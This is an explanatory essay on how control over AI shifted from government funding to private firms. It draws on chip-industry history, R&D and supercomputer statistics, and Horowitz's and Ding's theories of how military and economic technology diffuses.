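# Who controls AI as it passes from governments to firms

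## How AI moved from government funding to private firms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of computers for tasks that take intelligence when people do them, such as translating a text, recognising a face or writing a program. The field got its name from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College in the United States. For about the next half century, governments, above all the US Department of Defense, were its main funders, and universities did most of the research. Today private companies build nearly all the leading systems and own most of the computers that run them, and governments are among their customers.

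Whether governments have lost control of AI as it moved to private firms depends on what control means. The word covers four powers over a technology: to build it, to set the terms of its use, to deny it to others, and to stop it. With AI, different actors hold these powers at the same time. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, builds AI models. The European Union sets terms of use through its AI Act, which forbids certain practices regardless of who made the system, such as "social scoring" (ranking people by their behaviour and treating them worse for it). The US government has used the power to deny since 2022 by restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. A cloud company such as Amazon, which rents out computers over the internet, can stop a model by shutting down the machines it runs on, but only while the model stays on those machines. If a developer publishes a model's parameters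 (the numbers it learned in training), anyone can download and run this "open-weight" model, and no one can recall the copies once they have spread.

A general-purpose technology is one with uses across most of an economy. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) classes AI as one, like electricity and the internal combustion engine and unlike the missile or the tank. AI is also dual-use, with both civilian and military uses. Horowitz gives the example of image recognition, where much the same algorithm can tag holiday photographs or sort drone footage for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. People call the movement of military technology into civilian use "spin-off" or "trickle-down", depending on their point of view, according to *Interdiffusion of Military and Civil Technologies in the United States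 of America*. Spin-on is the movement of civilian technology into military use. Diffusion, the broadest of these terms, is the spread of a technology, or of a way of using it, from those who had it first to others.

### Public money and its collapses, 1956 to 2012

The Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity, financed the Dartmouth workshop, where AI research began. But the research needed computers, and in the United States the armed forces had paid for most of the early ones. ENIAC, which historians generally count as the first fully electronic American digital computer, was an army project for calculating artillery tables. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, by the economist David Mowery (2011), cites at least nineteen government-funded projects that produced electronic computers between 1945 and 1955. It also cites an estimate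 that federal money covered 59% of the computer research of seven large companies, including IBM and General Electric, from 1949 to 1959.

The US military funded much of the early research on AI. The Office of Naval Research paid for the perceptron, an early neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the links between simple units). From the early 1960s, the main funder was the Advanced Research Projects Agency (now DARPA), the Pentagon's office for speculative research. It made large grants with few conditions to a handful of universities, mainly MIT, Stanford and what became Carnegie Mellon.

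Government funding for AI was unsteady. In 1966 an expert committee told the US agencies that paid for machine translation that human translators were faster and cheaper, and most of the funding stopped. Three years later Congress required defence research to have a direct military purpose, which made open-ended grants harder to justify. In Britain the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the Science Research Council in 1973 that AI had not achieved what was promised, and support there shrank to a few universities. Researchers call such a collapse an "AI winter". DARPA began funding AI heavily again in 1983 through the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which it spent about a billion dollars over ten years. Companies also bought "expert systems", which applied rules taken from human specialists, and special computers to run them. The market for those computers collapsed in 1987, DARPA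 cut back at about the same time, and a second winter followed in which both government and private funding fell.

Public funders kept AI research going in the meantime. DARPA paid SRI, a Californian research institute, to develop a software assistant. SRI spun off a company called Siri from that work, and Apple bought it in 2010. From 2004, a publicly funded Canadian research institute supported a small group working on neural networks, which most of the field had given up on. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a "deep" network, one with many layers of units. They had trained it on two graphics cards made for video games.

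Google soon bought the three researchers' small company (2013) and the London laboratory DeepMind (2014). The method improved with more data and computing power, and the large internet companies had plenty of data and could pay for the chips. Jade Leung's Oxford thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), dates the commercial phase of AI from 2013. It describes the drivers of strategic technology as global corporations whose incentives are "commercial first and foremost", with public funders, where they still took part, mostly keeping at arm's length.

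### The integrated circuit as a precedent

The integrated circuit, or chip, which puts many electronic components on a single piece of semiconductor, went through something similar fifty years earlier, and the records of who bought it are unusually good. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first working one in 1958. The US army, navy and air force were each paying for their own miniaturisation schemes at the time, but his device fitted none of them, according to Anna Slomovic's *Anteing Up* (1988), a paper for the RAND Corporation. Kilby had no government funding. But his employer knew what the military wanted, and Mowery compares the prospect of a big defence contract to a prize that led the company to spend its own money. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, Robert Noyce estimated that an initial $2 million of government spending had grown into about $100 million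 of research. Noyce had an interest in the matter because he ran the semiconductor division of Fairchild, a leading supplier, but his estimate is consistent with the rest of this account.

Large orders for integrated circuits began in 1962. NASA chose them for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and the air force chose them for its Minuteman II missile. The Apollo computer took 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. Private buyers held back. IBM, then the biggest private customer of every major semiconductor maker, decided against using integrated circuits in its 360 series of computers. Higher volume lowered costs, by 20 to 30% for each doubling of cumulative output, according to an estimate that Mowery cites. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) reported that many early circuits had cost over $100 and that industrial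 buyers could by then get some types for a dollar.

Slomovic gives the sales year by year. The figures up to 1964 are estimates.

| Year | All shipments ($ million) | Shipments to the US government ($ million) | Government share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% |

"Government" here includes NASA, the CIA and the atomic energy and aviation agencies, so the military's own share was somewhat lower. Sources also disagree on the size of the share. For 1965, Slomovic puts it at 72% of $79 million, while Mowery puts it at 55% of the same total. For 1964, Electronics World put military sales at about 65%. Nobody disputes that the share fell, and Mowery's series continues down to 10% in 1978. It fell even though government purchases grew almost thirtyfold in the six years of the table, because other buyers'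 purchases grew faster.

The falling share mattered because the government had used its position as main buyer to set terms. The Pentagon required each supplier to arrange a "second source", another American firm able to make an identical chip, in case the first ran into trouble. Companies therefore had to give designs and manufacturing know-how to competitors. It is much harder for a customer who buys 10% of the output to ask for that. By the 1970s, chips built to military specifications often performed worse than commercial ones, though they stood up better to heat and vibration. The military's adoption of commercial technology ("spin-on") had begun to replace the commercial use of military technology ("spin-off").

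In 1980 the Pentagon tried to regain its influence with a programme for very-high-speed integrated circuits. It planned to spend a little over $200 million over six years, but the programme lasted ten years and cost nearly $900 million. Mowery judges that it failed, and sees this as evidence that the government had little influence left in a commercial market. Slomovic, writing while the work was still under way, was less critical because the contractors had met the technical goals of the first phase. But she found only one military system, a version of the F-111 aircraft, that was getting the chips. Intel had refused to take part. IBM had used proprietary technology in its chips, and the Pentagon could not force it to share that technology with rivals.

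A government's share of purchases is a fair measure of its power to set terms, at least when it works through contracts, but a poor measure of the power to build. Companies such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild held that power even when the government was buying everything they made.

The comparison with AI breaks down in one respect, because there was never a period when a defence ministry bought all of deep learning's output and could dictate how firms shared it. The first large users of the new networks after 2012 were the internet companies themselves, which used them for search, translation and sorting photographs. Whatever leverage the Pentagon once had over AI came from research grants, and it had little as a customer.

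### The shift in figures

#### Research spending

The longest data series covers all research and development (R&D) in the United States and comes from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency. According to NCSES's *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025), the federal government paid for 67% of the country's R&D in 1964 and business paid for 31%. Business overtook the federal government in 1980, and by 2022 the business share was 75% and the federal share 18%.

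As with chips, the federal share of U.S. R&D funding fell because business funding grew faster. According to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, federal funding in constant 2017 dollars nearly doubled, from $78 billion in 1964 to an estimated $148 billion in 2024. Business funding in 2024 was an estimated $592 billion.

The shift is also much weaker in research than in development, the costly work of turning findings into products. NCSES's *Business Sector Funded Half of U.S. Research Performance in 2022* covers only basic and applied research. SSTI, an American non-profit that follows research policy, gives figures for basic research only.

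| Kind of spending | Federal share | Business share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All R&D | 67% (1964), 18% (2022) | 31% (1964), 75% (2022) |
| Basic and applied research | 45% (2010), 34% (2022) | 38% (2010), 50% (2022) |
| Basic research | 70% (1961–70 average), 40% (2021) | under 20% (1961–70 average), 36% (2021) |

In 2021, the federal government was still the larger of the two funders of basic research, by a small margin. Federal funding also includes non-military research. Draca (2013) cites an estimate that the Defense Department paid for about 20% of American R&D over the post-war period, and about 30% at its peak around 1960.

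These figures cover everything from drugs to aircraft, so they provide context for AI funding but do not measure it. They also bear on only one form of control. Whoever pays for research can choose the topic and attach conditions to the results, and the US government now steers a much smaller part of American laboratories' work this way. Its power to stop a technology or deny it to others comes from law and does not shrink with its share of research funding.

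#### Who makes the models

The usual yardstick for AI itself is a list of "notable" models kept by Epoch AI, a research institute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on that list and finds that industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6%. Universities produced one on their own and five with companies, and other organisations produced the remaining two. OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) account for nearly half of industry's total.

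Epoch picks the models by hand, for technical advance, historical importance or heavy citation, so the list does not include every model. It would presumably omit one that an intelligence agency trained in secret. Still, a margin of 87 to one leaves little doubt that the power to build the best-known systems lies mainly with private firms.

Developers released 45 of the 95 models in the same data through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the company's computers. The company can then change its terms, refuse a customer or withdraw the model. Developers give up those powers when they release open weights without restrictions, the second most common form of release. They withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models, so outsiders, including government inspectors, would have trouble checking how those models were made without the developer's cooperation.

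Stanford HAI also points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Developers' ability to build AI therefore depends on a supplier that none of them owns and on the government of Taiwan, where most of its plants are.

#### Who owns the computers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public information to track the ownership of about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Each had at least 1% of the performance of the world's best AI supercomputer at the time. Companies' share of total performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The remaining systems had mixed ownership or large public subsidies.

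In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It had 27,648 AI chips and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. In March 2025 the leader was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. The largest public system known at that date, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of Colossus's performance. The leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year while the leading public ones grew 1.9-fold, a difference that compounded over six years. Pilz and colleagues describe a loop in which products such as GPT-3 brought in investment, the investment bought larger machines, and these produced better models that attracted more users and more money.

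The researchers estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but the shift they found toward companies is large enough that this isn't a serious weakness. The true shift is probably even larger, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do.

It is less clear how much control comes with ownership. Summit and similar machines served many branches of science, and Pilz and colleagues warn that they may not be comparable with machines built to train AI models. So the government led in computing power in 2019 but mostly used it for other work. Public bodies can also rent time on private machines through the cloud, which gives them access to more computing power than they own. About 75% of the performance in the dataset is in the United States, where Congress can pass laws about the chips even if a company owns them. A government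 without such machines on its territory has to bargain for access.

#### Capital spending

The gap is widest in money for buildings and chips. Project Stargate, a data-centre plan that OpenAI announced with partners in January 2025, would cost $500 billion. For government spending, Leung lists DARPA's AI Next campaign, a $2 billion commitment made in 2018, and a rise in defence investment in AI from $16 million to $93.1 million under that year's defence authorisation act. The 250-to-1 ratio between Stargate and AI Next is not a reliable measure of the gap, because the figures are years apart, Pentagon spending on AI has grown since 2018, and Stargate's figure is planned spending. A safer comparison is that the chips and other hardware for one xAI cluster cost more than three times as much as DARPA's entire campaign.

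Capital spending is the best guide to who will be able to build the next generation of frontier models (the most capable in existence at a given time), but a bad guide to who will be able to use them. The Pentagon can use a frontier model without training one itself. If companies pay for development and sell access, a modest defence budget may buy a great deal, provided the companies are willing to sell and the armed forces can change their habits enough to use the models. The ability to make such changes is part of what Horowitz calls "adoption capacity".

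### What governments never had

AI funding moved from states to firms, but it is misleading to suggest that governments once possessed AI and then lost it or gave it away. The US government mostly paid other people to do the work and let them publish it.

According to NCSES data, private businesses did 57% of federally funded R&D in 1964, the high point of federal funding ($44.6 billion of $78.4 billion). Government laboratories did a third. In 2024, businesses did an estimated 19% of the federally funded work, government laboratories 43% and universities 31%. If anything, the federal government now does a larger share of the research it funds than it did at the height of the Cold War, although federally funded research is a smaller share of all R&D.

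The research was also open, first in computing and then in AI. When the mathematician John von Neumann set out the design of EDVAC, the army's successor to ENIAC, his report circulated so widely that the army's own patent lawyers ruled its basic ideas unpatentable. This largely suited the American services, which thought they would need a broad industry and research base to exploit the computer. Mowery contrasts their attitude with that of the British and Soviet militaries. The university groups that depended on DARPA grants also published their results and trained students who could work wherever they liked, which was unthinkable in nuclear weapons work. A company entering AI in 2013 could read the published research and hire the people who had written it.

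A government could also have power over a technology it had not paid for. Bell Telephone Laboratories, a private company's research arm, invented the transistor in 1947 without direct funding from the Defense Department. In June 1948 its managers privately demonstrated the transistor to senior military researchers before telling the public. According to Mowery, one reason was to find out whether the military would classify the invention, which would have restricted its civilian use. The military did not demand classification, but the managers evidently believed that it could, and that the transistor might then be kept off the market.

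Governments have lost some of their power to build AI and to set terms for it, two of the four powers. They used to own the largest machines suitable for AI, but companies now do, so governments are less able to build it themselves. They also used to pay for most of the research and could set terms as its main funder, but now they are one customer among many. They still hold their legal powers to deny and to stop, although some models are beyond the reach of those powers because their weights have been published. A ministry that wants a frontier model today has to rent one, on terms it negotiates with the owner or imposes by law.

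## The diffusion view: commercial technology spreads fast, and advantage goes to those who use it best

A government loses less by renting a frontier model if rival suppliers soon offer something similar and if the results depend mainly on how well the government uses it. Horowitz has defended versions of both claims about AI since 2018, using a theory he developed from older weapons. Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, argues from economic history that great powers rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies, and that who invented it matters less. Both men compare states with other states, so applying their arguments to governments and companies requires additional premises.

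### Money and organisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz asked why some armed forces adopt a new way of fighting while others do not. Kenneth Waltz, an influential theorist of the balance of power, had suggested that states quickly copy whatever military technology works, but later research found that they do so much less consistently. Horowitz studied military innovations, which he defines as significant changes in how an armed force organises itself and fights, so a new technology such as the tank does not qualify by itself. Blitzkrieg, the German way of using tanks together with radios, trucks and aircraft, was an innovation.

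His explanation, adoption-capacity theory, is based on two requirements for adopting an innovation. The first, financial intensity, depends on the innovation's cost per unit and whether its technology is commercial or purely military. With commercial technology, civilian buyers share the cost of the research and the factories. The second, organisational capital, is an organisation's ability to change its tasks, training and ranks to use the innovation. An air force run by former fighter pilots may have plenty of money for drones and still hesitate to buy them, because drones lower the status of flying fighters, the job that got those officers promoted to general.

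Nobody can observe organisational capital directly, so Horowitz looks for three signs of it. He expects an armed force to change more easily if it spends heavily on research and development, is young, and broadly defines its "critical task" (what its members think the organisation is for). For example, a navy that sees its purpose as controlling the sea can adopt new ideas more easily than one that sees its purpose as winning battles between battleships.

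An innovation can demand much or little of either thing, which gives four combinations.

| Money needed | Organisational change needed | What Horowitz expects | Case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | Few adopt it, and slowly; whoever masters it first keeps the edge longest | Aircraft carriers |
| High | Low | Rich states adopt it, including the established powers | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Young, flexible organisations adopt it; older ones often fail to, however rich | Suicide terrorism |
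| Low | Low | Nearly everyone adopts it quickly, and nobody gains for long | None of his four |

Nuclear weapons were very expensive, mainly because of the plants that make the explosive material, but an air force that already had bombers could adopt atomic bombs without rethinking its mission. This case also shows a limit of the theory, because Japan and Germany have for decades had the money and skill to build the bomb and have chosen not to. We can use capacity to judge who could adopt a technology, but not who will want to.

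Suicide terrorism required few resources beyond explosives and a recruit, but a group had to develop new ways to find and prepare attackers, and be willing to lose them. Hezbollah, Hamas and the Tamil Tigers adopted it, while the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which had long-established methods, never did. This is the only one of the four cases in which the adopters were not states.

The remaining case is the battle fleet of the early twentieth century. In 1906 Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, a battleship whose main armament was all heavy guns, as part of a wider reform in which Admiral John Fisher scrapped old ships and brought squadrons home from distant stations. Only rich navies could follow. Germany, which had a young navy and a large steel industry, began its own dreadnoughts within about a year, so Britain had little time to benefit from being first. States that could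 not follow could ally with a state that had the innovation, look for a counter to it, or stay neutral, and Horowitz counts these as responses too.

In *The Spread of Military Innovations* (2014), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, two scholars of military technology, re-examined the terrorism case. They objected to Horowitz's measure of organisational capital, which depends heavily on a group's age. An old group may avoid suicide attacks because it has become rigid, because it has safer ways to reach its targets, or because its supporters would object, and we can't tell which from its age. Gilli and Gilli put more weight on tactical incentives, meaning what a group stood to gain given the defences it faced.

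Horowitz can answer that his signs are at least visible in advance, so they could turn out wrong. He concedes a version of the problem in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, where he warns that arguments from an organisation's culture risk tautology, because it is hard to know whether an organisation can adopt something until it has tried. He points to Emily Goldman's work on the Ottoman Empire as a model for measuring openness beforehand. The objection seems to me more damaging for forecasts than for history, since historians can read what admirals wrote about a new ship.

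### The aircraft carrier

Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. The Royal Navy was then the best in the world at fighting with battleships, and its officers saw planes mainly as spotters for those ships, which could find the enemy fleet and report where shells were falling. The American and Japanese navies were rising powers with less invested in the battleship. They came to treat the carrier as a moving airfield whose planes could attack an enemy far beyond the range of any gun.

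Horowitz attributes the difference to organisation. Admirals who had made their careers in battleships ran many of the world's navies, and carrier warfare made their experience less valuable. A competing explanation for Britain is also organisational. The Royal Air Force controlled naval aviation from 1918 until the late 1930s, so the people who developed the aircraft did not answer to the people who ran the ships. The Royal Navy did grasp at least part of the idea. In November 1940 its carrier planes disabled three Italian battleships in harbour at Taranto, a year before Japan sent six carriers against Pearl Harbor. By then Britain was behind in the number and quality of its carrier aircraft, and in using several carriers together.

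Carriers were hard to copy even for countries that understood their purpose. A crew has to launch and recover planes from a moving deck while the ship coordinates with the rest of the fleet, and the 2018 article describes how hard other countries found this. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. By 2018, China had worked on carrier operations for two decades and was only starting to become competent. Money mattered as well. Japan had the skill before the United States entered the war, but it could not replace the four carriers it lost at Midway in 1942 nearly as fast as American yards launched new ones.

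Britain therefore could build carriers before anyone else but gained less from them than two navies that came later. This supports the claim that advantage goes to the best user, but not the claim that technology spreads fast, since carriers had no commercial market and few navies have ever operated large ones.

Railways are a closer match for AI. Commercial demand for fast shipping helped to build dense rail networks around the world, which made it hard for any one country to keep an advantage in railways. By the mid-nineteenth century, every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph. The Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to move and concentrate its forces, and it defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. Other armies then reorganised along similar lines, so the best user's advantage also wears off, although Prussia's lasted long enough to create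 a unified Germany.

### Why Horowitz expected AI to spread

Horowitz had to adapt his theory before applying it to AI, because in 2018 no military use of AI counted as an innovation by his definition. He thought the field had not yet reached the equivalent of the first tanks in the First World War.

He starts from the claim that AI is an enabler and not a weapon. It can steer a vehicle or a swarm of drones, sort and interpret information, and help commanders plan and coordinate an operation. Each of these changes something a military already has, so rivals find it hard to judge how far ahead anyone is. An analyst can watch a shipyard build an aircraft carrier, but an MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone that a pilot flies remotely, would look the same from the outside if an algorithm were flying it.

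Next he considers what AI costs. Algorithms are software, which is cheap to copy, but developers need a lot of computing hardware to train an advanced one. Running it afterward takes much less. The cost of entry therefore falls mostly on whoever trains the system, and a country that can obtain a trained one avoids much of it.

The argument depends mostly on commercial incentives. Companies in many industries want AI for their own purposes, so they pay for its development, sell it abroad, and copy one another when something works. Horowitz adds that many AI developers shared their work openly. Google, for example, released its machine-learning software TensorFlow to the public in 2015, and safety researchers published methods so that others would use them. Governments benefit because they can more easily draw on companies that already have a market reason to develop or copy a technology.

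If AI does spread in this way, others will catch up with innovators sooner, so first-mover advantages will shrink and a lead in quality will not last. Horowitz also concludes that armed forces with systems of similar quality may go back to competing on numbers, after decades in which the leading militaries bought fewer and better machines. He expects many countries to compete, so he thinks the space race, which two governments ran for national purposes, is a poor comparison. He prefers the rivalry in steel, chemicals and electricity around 1900, when Britain, Germany, France, Japan, the United States and others were all trying to build the leading industries at home.

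Organisations therefore make the difference, and some uses of AI require much more organisational change than others. Project Maven, which automates the analysis of drone footage, does not threaten any high-status job in the armed forces. An AI system that helped to manage a whole battle would need new specialists, new training, and promotion rules that let those specialists rise. It might also favour swarms of cheap machines over the few expensive aircraft on which officers now build careers. Horowitz expects the most resistance to this kind of system. He thinks the risk is highest for the leading military power, whose officers may wrongly believe they are still ahead until events prove otherwise.

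He named Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore as countries whose firms might lead in AI or follow close behind. That list has not held up well so far, since the three developers with the most notable models in 2025 were all American or Chinese. The ability to use AI has spread much further than the ability to build the best models.

### When AI would not spread

Horowitz presented fast diffusion as one of two scenarios, but people who cite him for the claim that AI spreads quickly tend to leave out the other. In that scenario, the uses of AI that matter most in war have no civilian equivalent. A company may want software to run a factory, but not to direct a large military operation while an enemy tries to deceive it. Even ordinary image recognition needs extra protection against hacking and jamming before soldiers can rely on it. If some components are secret, rivals have to steal the technology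 or work it out from what they can observe.

The cost of computing could have a similar effect. If training the best systems becomes too expensive for companies in most countries, Horowitz expects AI to spread only through trade, agreements between governments, or espionage. The first to adopt it would then keep their advantage for longer. The contest would narrow to the United States, China and perhaps Russia, though power could still shift greatly among them if one uses AI much better than the others.

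Competition would be no calmer if the technology spread slowly. A state has a reason to rush if it thinks it could never catch up, or if it thinks everyone else is about to get the technology. In both cases, Horowitz expects governments to assume the worst about rivals whose progress they can't measure.

Gilli and Gilli argued more strongly for slow diffusion in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). They argue that weapons have become so much more complex since the late nineteenth century that they are now far harder to imitate, even for a country with money, access to world markets and good spies. Imperial Germany matched the Dreadnought quickly, whereas China has had great difficulty matching the American F-22 stealth fighter despite extensive espionage. They argue that spies can steal designs but not the experience that engineers and firms gained by making thousands of parts work together,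 much of which is not written down.

Horowitz had already given one reply in the 2018 article, where he calls stealth an outlier that has proved uniquely hard to copy. A second reply, specific to AI, is that nobody has to reverse-engineer an open-weight model, because the published file is the working system. Gilli and Gilli could answer that a model is only one component, and that connecting it to sensors, radios and weapons is the kind of integration they consider difficult. Horowitz's account of aircraft carriers also relies on this difficulty, so the two sides are closer than the exchange suggests.

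Drones offer some evidence for both views. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), Gilli and Gilli argued that few states could make good use of advanced drones, because these depend on communications, bases and trained staff. This still describes large machines like the Reaper fairly well. But cheap, small drones with commercial parts have spread roughly as Horowitz would expect. In Ukraine since 2022, both armies have used them in enormous numbers and have changed their tactics every few months.

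AI since 2018 fits neither of Horowitz's scenarios completely. The technology is commercial, as in the fast scenario, but almost no one can afford a training machine on the scale of xAI's Colossus, as in the slow one. In Horowitz's theory, a commercial market makes a technology cheaper to adopt. Commercial demand has made frontier models cheap to use but much more expensive to build. Whether AI "diffuses fast" therefore depends on whether the phrase refers to training a frontier model, running an open one, or buying access to a model from its owner.

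### Is there a finish line?

The strongest challenge to the diffusion view comes from people who expect AI to reach a point after which followers no longer matter. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can match people across most kinds of mental work. If the first country to build AGI could lock in its economic or military lead, adopting AI well would not help other countries much.

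Horowitz wrote in 2018 that AGI would be a finish line only if there were a clear reward for being first rather than a close second. He thought it unlikely that AGI would arrive as a distinct event, or that one country's lead would be large enough to consolidate before others caught up. He didn't argue for this in detail because the article was about narrow systems that do one task.

He supplied one later in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay written with his frequent co-author Lauren Kahn. Volta built the first battery in 1799 and Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, but most homes did not have sockets until many years later. No one captured the market for electricity or stopped others from improving on the work. Likewise, a German engineer invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but Ford, an American company, was the first to dominate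 the car market, because of its production methods and not its engines. The essay also argues that AI models had hardly got past the weaknesses they showed in 2022, such as shallow reasoning. That claim describes the models of mid-2025 and has dated quickly, but the historical argument does not depend on it.

James Fearon offers a different reason in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that Horowitz co-edited. He argues that AGI would not let a state reliably destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons in a single strike, because the attacker could never test such a plan and the defender could hide, move or disguise its weapons. So even a state with an enormous lead in AI could not safely invade another nuclear power. If he is right, a country might win the AGI race and still be unable to impose its will on rivals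 with nuclear weapons.

The best reply to the electricity comparison is that AI, unlike electricity, may do the research for its own next generation. In *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (McGuire, Duffy and colleagues), a set of short forecasts from January 2026 to which Horowitz also contributed, Chris McGuire argues that AI improvements are becoming self-reinforcing. He cites the head of the AI company Anthropic, who said that its model Claude was writing most of the code for new versions of itself. If AI speeds up AI research, the leader may improve faster than followers can copy it, and Horowitz could no longer infer from fast diffusion that first-mover advantages are small. History cannot settle this, because no earlier general-purpose technology did much of the work of improving itself. The length of time that leading AI models have stayed ahead is better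 evidence.

### What Horowitz has changed

In his part of the January 2026 forecasts, Horowitz still calls AI a general-purpose technology, as he did in 2018, and considers superintelligence unlikely in 2026. In 2018 he focused mostly on how fast AI would spread between countries. He now proposes "adoption" as the AI word of the year and describes the Pentagon as still mostly experimenting. Two of his articles for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think-tank, are also about adoption, judging by their titles. One from August 2025 is about whether the Pentagon is slowing AI adoption, and one from February 2026 is about military adoption outpacing international cooperation. He had worked on the problem himself as a deputy assistant secretary of defence from 2022 to 2024.

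In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz writes that leadership in technology is "less than half the battle" in military power. His earlier work was mainly about armed forces that adopt technology too little or too late. Here he also describes forces that adopt it too eagerly, which is probably his most important addition to the theory.

He divides the life of a new technology into three periods. Early on, users think it works better than it does. This leads to automation bias, in which people accept a machine's answer over better evidence. His example is the American Patriot missile crews who trusted a faulty identification system in 2003 and fired on friendly aircraft. After such accidents, users may trust the technology less than it deserves, even as it improves, which he calls a trust gap. Union generals in the American Civil War, for instance,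 were slow to accept repeating rifles that already worked. Expectations come to match performance only with experience, a state he calls calibration.

This complicates the idea that advantage goes to those who use AI best, because using it best no longer means using it soonest or most. A government may also struggle to tell which period it is in. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to trust it too much, more so than people with none. The 2026 article adds that an early accident can turn an organisation against a technology altogether and reverse adoption. Horowitz admits that the three periods are a conceptual model and that some products, such as DVD players, never went through a cycle of hype and disappointment.

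He has also become more specific about which AI matters to armed forces. In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, he said that AI could be part of every military system within a decade, but that a chatbot trained on the internet would not help anyone detect a Russian missile launch sooner, because that takes specialised data. This mixes his two scenarios from 2018. General models come from companies and spread commercially, while some of the highest-stakes uses depend on data that only governments have or can simulate.

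His view on chips supports the same conclusion. When the Trump administration decided to give China more access to American AI chips, Horowitz thought this was more likely to help Chinese firms compete with American ones, even at the frontier, than to weaken China's incentive to develop its own suppliers. If access to foreign chips can make that much difference, hardware is still limiting the spread of the ability to build frontier models, as he thought it might in 2018.

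### Ding on how great powers rise

Horowitz's theory concerns armed forces, while Ding's, set out most fully in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), concerns the economies that pay for them. In the older account of how technology changes the ranking of powers, a country gets ahead in a few new, fast-growing industries, called leading sectors, earns very large profits from them while it has little competition, and overtakes the previous leader. On that account, the important period is just after the breakthrough, and what matters is who made it.

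Ding thinks this misses how general-purpose technologies work. They add little to growth at first, because factories, offices and training all have to change before most businesses can use them. The large gains come decades later and are spread over many industries. The country that benefits most is therefore the one where the technology spreads furthest through the economy, even if it was invented elsewhere. In a summary by ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, diffusion of general-purpose technologies drives long-term productivity growth, and that growth decides which powers lead.

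Ding argues that a general-purpose technology spreads when a country has many people with ordinary engineering skill in it, and common standards that let them apply the same methods in different industries. A few brilliant researchers can produce a breakthrough, but they can't install it in thousands of firms. So he focuses more on the colleges and technical schools that train average engineers than on elite laboratories.

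He tests this on three industrial revolutions:

- In the first, from the late eighteenth century, Britain moved ahead of its rivals. Accounts based on leading sectors emphasise cotton. Ding emphasises the use of machinery across many trades, and the large number of British mechanics who could build and repair it. France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools but fewer people of this kind.
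- In the second, before the First World War, the United States became the leading economy. Germany was ahead in chemicals, the most advanced science-based industry of the time. American firms spread machine tools and standardised parts more widely, and American colleges trained mechanical engineers in larger numbers.
- In the third, in the late twentieth century, Japan took the lead in important parts of electronics, including memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It did not. Ding's explanation is that American businesses made wider use of computers, with the help of a larger supply of graduates in computer science and software.

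Japan is the most useful of the three cases because the two theories predict different outcomes. Under one of them, Japan's dominance of the leading sector should have moved it to the top, but it stalled. Three cases are a small sample, though, and Japan's stall has other explanations, including the collapse of a property and share bubble around 1990 and a shrinking workforce. Ding also compares countries statistically and finds that those with a broader base of software skills tend to use computers more widely. Part of that link could run the other way, since a country that uses many computers will train people to program them.

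People who accept the theory still disagree about which country it favours now. ChinaTalk presents Ding's work as showing that China is worse at spreading technology than at producing it. By contrast, Culbreth (2026), in *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*, cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that the United States is chasing breakthroughs while China concentrates on diffusion. *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* points to China's AI Plus Initiative, which aims for widespread adoption in particular industries by 2027. These claims are compatible, because Chan and the essay describe what China is trying to do, while Ding describes how well it has done so far. China may be making diffusion a priority because it has been bad at it.

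### Electricity as a military technology

Ding and Allan Dafoe combine the economic and military arguments in *Engines of Power* (2023). They criticise research on military innovation for concentrating on narrow technologies such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers, although steam engines, electricity and computers arguably changed war more. They call the military effect of these general-purpose technologies a "general-purpose military transformation". They argue that it reaches many parts of an armed force, comes late, works partly through indirect gains in productivity, and favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the same technology.

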